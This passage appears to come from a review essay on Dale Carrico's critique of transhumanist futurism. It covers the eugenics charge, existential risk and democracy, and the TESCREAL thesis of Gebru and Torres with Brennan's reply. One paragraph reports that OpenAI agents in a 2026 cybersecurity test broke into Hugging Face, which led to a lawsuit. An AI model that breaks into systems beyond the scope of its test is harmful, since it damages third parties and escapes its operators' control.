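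Prisco made a similar point in response to Jones, who had worried that radical ideas such as mind uploading might "distort" scientific priorities. Prisco answered that "influence" was the better word, and that citizens, including transhumanists, have a democratic right to influence policy. He then accused Carrico himself of being unable to tolerate diversity, saying that Carrico told other people what they must think and want.

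The second part is weak, since Carrico was only criticising people, and Prisco himself granted that he had "no power to enforce conformity". The first part is stronger, because a transhumanist who lobbies for research on ageing is taking part in the kind of public contest that Carrico recommended. Carrico argued in 2008 that subcultures want to prevail over their opponents while democrats want to reconcile differences. But environmentalists and socialists also want to prevail, and he didn't criticise them for it.

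### The eugenics charge

If there is no single human ideal, somebody has to decide what counts as an enhanced person. Carrico expected that powerful institutions or self-appointed experts would decide, regardless of what the people concerned wanted. He argued that transhumanists identify with an imagined superior human and turn away from the varied humanity around them, which he called "a de facto eugenicist politics".

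He brought the same charge against the bioconservatives. They would ban safe treatments that people want to protect an imaginary ideal of the natural human. He called them "supernative" futurists because the golden age they defend is as unreal as the transhumanists' glorious future. They also tend to believe the transhumanists' boasts. Lewis, for example, feared that scientific "Conditioners" would soon be able to remake human nature at will, and counted contraception among the threats.

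Anissimov objected that he only wanted to make enhancement available. Another transhumanist told Carrico that he hoped for a more diverse humanity, not a perfected one. Carrico told him to look hard at the company he was keeping, which doesn't answer the objection. "Eugenics" is the wrong word for adults choosing different changes for their own reasons, which Carrico's own 2005 rule of consent would allow.

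The charge of eugenics is much fairer against anyone who would override consent. Carrico wanted critics to document, among other things, futurists' talk of deafness as child abuse. Many cases also fall between free consent and coercion. If employers come to expect a drug that sharpens concentration, workers may take it without being forced and still have little real choice. Carrico's insistence that consent be free of duress is more useful in such cases than the accusation of eugenics.

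### Existential risk and who gets to decide

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. In 2008 Carrico wrote on Amor Mundi that futurists who dwell on such risks "too readily provide rationales for the circumvention of democratic politics". He accepted that some dangers were real, naming climate change and the spread of weapons, but worried about how people would respond to them. When the stakes seem total and time seems short, public debate looks too slow, and decisions pass to whoever has the money, laboratories or soldiers to act quickly. In the P2P Foundation passage he described this as sending deliberation "down corporate-militarist avenues", such as geoengineering, giant infrastructure and centralised responses.

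Bambi replied that any warning can be put to this use, including warnings about global warming, and noted that transhumanists wanted authorities to control AI research and nanotechnology laboratories, their own favourite fields. Central control can also be democratic. Hughes discussed Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single highest decision-making agency for the world, which Bostrom said could be a dictatorship, a machine or a democratic world republic. Carrico himself called for a democratic world federation in 2005, so he judges central control by whether the public can hold the decision-makers to account.

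Some scholars of existential risk have reached similar conclusions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that their field's dominant approach does not represent most people's values and fits the interests of elites who are adding to the danger.

A related claim, that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI does now, is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants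 then rated the various risks.

The catastrophic items led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

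*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines, whereas Carrico was talking about who makes the decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the study leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

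Warnings of extinction may not move the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is extinction. If talk of extinction has had a large political effect, it has probably been through officials, donors and companies, roughly the groups Carrico would have looked at.

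There is some evidence that AI futurism has served those already in power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered the power of the big technology companies. They also argue that alarming claims by prominent figures such as Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman bring attention, political influence and venture capital. Grba (2025) also argues that speculation about superintelligence drives industry practice and feeds corporate rhetoric. Such claims make commercial sense, since a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for the investment boom, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush to build more such systems then made people worry.

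The effects on policy have not all favoured the companies. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. The Center also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have constrained some very powerful firms by requiring safety testing and making large AI companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it.

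Two developments of 2026 also count against Carrico's prediction. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Carrico (2015) had complained that talk of intelligent machines lets people disown what they do with them, as when they call "autonomous" weapons the killers. Describing the break-in as a "warning shot" encourages that mistake by making it sound like news about AI in general. California argues instead that the company is responsible, and a public court will now hear that argument.

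The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Carrico would not have objected to this in principle, since he said in 2009 that accountable authorities may rightly regulate software. But some lawyers think a research exemption puts tests like OpenAI's outside the law. And the companies had already decided, without asking anyone, to build and test these agents. Public bodies have gained real power over AI companies, but so far they have mostly used it after the companies have acted.

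None of this shows whether futurism causes the harm or only accompanies it. Carrico usually wrote that futurist talk "conduces to" the benefit of incumbents, which is compatible with either. When he explained why automation had enriched so few people, he blamed weak unions and the lack of progressive taxes, which would have had the same effect if nobody had predicted a Singularity. To show that futurism itself did damage, he needed to identify a decision that would have gone differently without it. His story about the senators would be an example, but he didn't document it. Gleiberman tries to come closer in *Effective Altruism* by arguing that leaders and funders of the effective altruism movement deliberately made transhumanism respectable by recasting it as the prevention of existential risks. Even if that is right, it explains how the ideas spread but doesn't identify whom they hurt.

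The best evidence of a causal link between futurism and power is the AI companies that set out to build superintelligence and now have great power. Carrico can't easily use this evidence, though, because he claimed that the superlatives had no definite effect on what anyone did. If that were true, futurism could not have had the "disproportionate and deranging influence" he also accused it of having.

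## Later critics and the question of influence on the TESCREAL critique

Richard Jones is the clearest case of a writer who openly took up Carrico's argument. Jones had criticised transhumanism as an experimental scientist, mostly over molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading, and by 2015 he feared that this had achieved little. People with a scientific background could share some of his doubts and still think the movement mostly harmless, or even good publicity for science. In *Does transhumanism matter?* he turned to Carrico, whom he called the most persistent proponent of a different criticism, based on the movement's similarity to mainstream futurology.

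Jones summarised Carrico's 2013 essay and added points of his own. He argued that rapid progress in computing leads people to assume that healthcare and clean energy are advancing as fast, when both urgently need to speed up. He also described how futurist ideas gain authority, which Carrico had left rather vague. A futurist can make a good living by telling rich people that they deserve their wealth and will get more of it. Because the rich then treat the futurist with respect, other people do too. Jones suggested that transhumanism "constitutes the state religion of Californian techno-neoliberalism", and that its purpose, like that of any state religion, is to justify the people in power. The phrase combines Carrico's religious and political charges, and Carrico quoted it with delight.

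Jones made the case in a short free book, *Against Transhumanism*. Prisco found the book through Carrico's blog. In January 2016 he summed up its fifth chapter as "Carrico minus insults" and expected people to take it more seriously than Carrico's original.

The P2P Foundation, which promotes cooperation among equals, also brought Carrico's work to new readers by republishing it. It introduced one passage as "an easy summary of his main arguments", though new readers may find phrases like "technodevelopmental deliberation" difficult.

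### What the prose and the ridicule cost him

In February 2009, a reader called Mike asked in the comments under Carrico's reply to Hughes on Amor Mundi, "Dammit, Dale, must you write this way?" Mike had needed about ten readings to understand one sentence, and he thought many more people would agree with Carrico if they could follow him. Carrico replied that he couldn't imagine finding the sentence difficult. He said he was always answering objections in his head, and that his attempts to write more simply had made things worse. He suggested that his usefulness might come from other people who understood enough to translate him.

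Richard Jones did that six years later. In *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms*, Carrico recommended Jones to anyone who found Carrico's own writing "a chore".

The regular commenter jimf thought clearer prose would never have won over transhumanists. But at least one potential ally, a left-wing transhumanist commenting in the same thread, at first saw Carrico as an opponent. After arguing with Carrico and reading more of the blog, this commenter said the two disagreed only about what transhumanism is and what it implies.

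The insults attracted some readers. Prisco remembered laughing for ten minutes at a series aimed at him. The blogger at The New Atlantis who objected to the term "Robot Cultists" also quoted one of Carrico's rants at length and added "Hear, hear." But the only writer known to have built on the argument at length rewrote it without the insults.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced a similar critique that soon became much better known than Carrico's. Gebru studies bias in AI systems, and Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, is a former member of the movement the critique attacks. They published the full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

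Carrico wrote about the first three movements. Cosmism, in Ben Goertzel's modern form, is the hope that our descendants will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, or even that they outweigh nearly everything else.

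Torres explained the origin of the acronym at a public event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* While drafting the paper, they and Gebru kept having to list the affiliations of the people they discussed, so they used the acronym instead. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected the Singularity, worked closely with Goertzel, influenced rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

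The thesis has two main parts. The first is that the bundle descends from eugenics. Gebru and Torres distinguish an earlier wave of eugenicists, who tried to control which people had children, from a later one that relies on genetic engineering and other technologies. They place transhumanism in the later wave. Globaia, a digest of the paper, gives their main evidence:

- The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
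- In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence.
- In 2002, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children, among existential risks.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ, according to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist and co-author of the paper on democratising risk.

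The other part is that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most kinds of intellectual work. One reason is longtermist arithmetic. Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the part of the universe we can reach. If that is right, lowering the risk of extinction by only one part in 10^40 saves, on average, 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Everything then seems to depend on whether AGI goes well or badly.

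The other reason is the people and money involved. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres told R. U. Sirius (2023) that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had received $100,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spoken at Singularity Summits. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Musk and Thiel had funded DeepMind, and that panic over Google's purchase of DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI. People who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic. Gebru said most of Anthropic's money at that time came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

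This second part is the stronger one. Carrico never identified a decision that would have gone differently without futurism, and the founding of DeepMind may be one. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also expect to make billions. Profit adequately explains why large companies spend so much on AI now, but it is a weaker explanation for why anyone started a company to build general intelligence when most researchers thought the goal eccentric.

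The evidence on eugenics is weaker. Huxley's career is evidence about the history of a word and an idea, but not about what a programmer at an AI company believes. The mailing-list messages and the scoring scheme are more relevant, since they show ugly or foolish attitudes inside particular groups. But DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, claims more broadly that racism, ableism and similar attitudes "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI. A collection of bad examples can't show how widespread those attitudes are. Carrico's claims about most transhumanists had the same weakness.

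The paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's ancestry or motives, so someone could accept it and still think the acronym useless. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, engineers can test a system for safety when it has a specific application, but they can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything.

### A resemblance, not a documented debt

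There is no known evidence that Gebru or Torres cited Carrico or otherwise drew on his work, or that recent books and scholarship on Silicon Valley's beliefs did. Influence remains possible, but present evidence shows only that his critique and the TESCREAL critique are similar.

Torres's account of their own path supports the same conclusion. They first encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s, when Carrico was writing most actively, and one of their first published papers criticised it, so they could have come across him then. But when they told the Truthdig audience why they later left longtermism, they mentioned scholars who weren't white men, problems in population ethics and the history of utopian movements that turned violent. They also told Sirius that other writers had described the same phenomenon under different names. They gave as examples "the mindset", from the media theorist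 Douglas Rushkoff, and "the tech right", from the right-wing writer Richard Hanania, but not Carrico's "superlativity", though it was an obvious candidate.

Carrico's critique and the TESCREAL critique could easily have developed their similarities independently, because their targets overlap so much. Both address Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Goertzel.

| Subject | Carrico | Gebru and Torres |
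| --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | Futurists borrow the appeal of God's attributes | A "secular religion" promises utopia and threatens apocalypse |
| Eugenics | It follows from preferring an ideal human to actual people | It came down from twentieth-century eugenicists through transhumanism |
| Elite interests | Talk of inevitability suits whoever already has power | Particular billionaires fund the ideas and benefit from them |
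| Where the movement comes from | Advertising, consultancy and the internet boom | Institutes, mailing lists, conferences and donors |
| Existential risk | Emergencies become a pretext for bypassing democracy | Vast numbers of future people make present suffering look trivial |

Carrico and Gebru make very similar points about religion. Carrico describes a friendly and an unfriendly "Robot God", and Gebru likewise calls utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin. She adds that the same people offer to bring about the utopia and to guard against the apocalypse, so they must be in charge either way.

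Torres's history also illustrates Carrico's point that talk of inevitability silences objections. Torres told Sirius that they had given up opposing transhumanism partly because they came to believe nobody could stop the technologies. Joining and trying to improve the outcome then seemed the sensible course.

Carrico and Torres differ more over eugenics. Carrico's charge of eugenics does not depend on transhumanism's historical lineage. Torres thinks that altering embryos to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible in some circumstances, but worries that it would lead to enhancement. Carrico's rule of consent did not distinguish between preventing disease and enhancement. Hughes had placed the Center for Genetics and Society, which later shared the TESCREAL abstract, in a "bioconservative" network in the text Carrico was answering in 2009. So people who accept the later critique may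 belong to a camp that Carrico also opposed.

The two critiques differ most in method. Carrico analyzes the language people use and connects fringe futurism with ordinary marketing, while Gebru and Torres trace personal connections, funding and the origins of ideas. Carrico's claim is harder to disprove but also less informative. If no founder of an AI company had ever read Bostrom, Gebru and Torres's thesis would be seriously weakened, but Carrico could still say that the companies' advertising promised transcendence.

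Torres sometimes resorts to Carrico's kind of evidence. When Sirius doubted that Silicon Valley executives really believed in trillions of future people, Torres agreed that many executives wouldn't even call themselves transhumanists, but said their worldview "looks a lot like longtermism".

### Brennan's reply and how far it reaches Carrico

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym is useful for explaining to outsiders what opposing sides in the AI debate have in common. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted the rest. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

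Hughes, who had defended transhumanism against Carrico, made a harsher version of this objection. He and Eli Sennesh argued on IEET's blog that TESCREAL is a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups together philosophies with incompatible tenets.

Torres had partly conceded the point to Sirius, acknowledging that some transhumanists were socialists and some were Mormons. But Torres said the term was meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements, which had become the most influential. That is a fair reason for studying Bostrom more closely than Hughes, but not for using one name for everybody.

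Jones had faced the same objection in 2015, when a commenter said that Kurzweil had little in common with careful thinkers such as Bostrom. Jones answered that the movement enjoyed the publicity Kurzweil brought and that he couldn't remember prominent transhumanists repudiating him. In 2009, though, Anissimov had told Carrico that his own circle's claims were "so different than what Kurzweil argues".

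The objection applies only in part to Carrico's label "Robot Cultists". His 2004 complaint about the label "transhumanist" was nearly the same as Brennan's point, and when he later attacked the movement's "big tent", he knew how much its members disagreed. Someone who thinks their alliance is harmless will still find "Robot Cultists" unfair.

Brennan also answers the charge of religion: if working together for a better world is enough to make a religion, "I'm all for religion." This reply applies to Carrico as much as to Torres, and it resembles Cannon's reply of 2008. Carrico would answer that he had no quarrel with faith in its proper place.

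Two of Brennan's other arguments against Torres don't apply to Carrico. Brennan argues that Torres mistakes ordinary philosophical thought experiments for plans, and that most people who fear AI think the danger is fairly likely and close, so their concern doesn't depend on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations. Carrico's case never relied on that calculation. Brennan also objects that Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, which would be disastrous for premature babies and anyone else who depends on medical technology. Carrico wanted more public investment in medicine and renewable energy, and called himself as big a "geek" about both as anybody he had met.

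Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. If you think AI could kill everyone within thirty years, you worry about AI, and otherwise you worry more about climate change: "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Brennan's own example shows that this is too strong, because people who agree on the facts reach different conclusions depending on their philosophy. Given the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in a thousand chance that climate change causes extinction, Brennan says, most people should give the climate somewhat more attention, while a longtermist should consider temporarily banning aeroplanes.

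But the facts matter a great deal, and both critiques have a problem with them. In 2023 Torres saw no obvious path from language models such as ChatGPT to real AGI, and said they would bet against a Singularity by 2045. It is too early to settle that bet, but the first judgement looks much weaker now, given what systems developed from such models can do in mathematics. Torres had at least said that the question was outside their expertise. Carrico had declined to debate feasibility, so he had less reason than Torres to revise his view as the machines improved.
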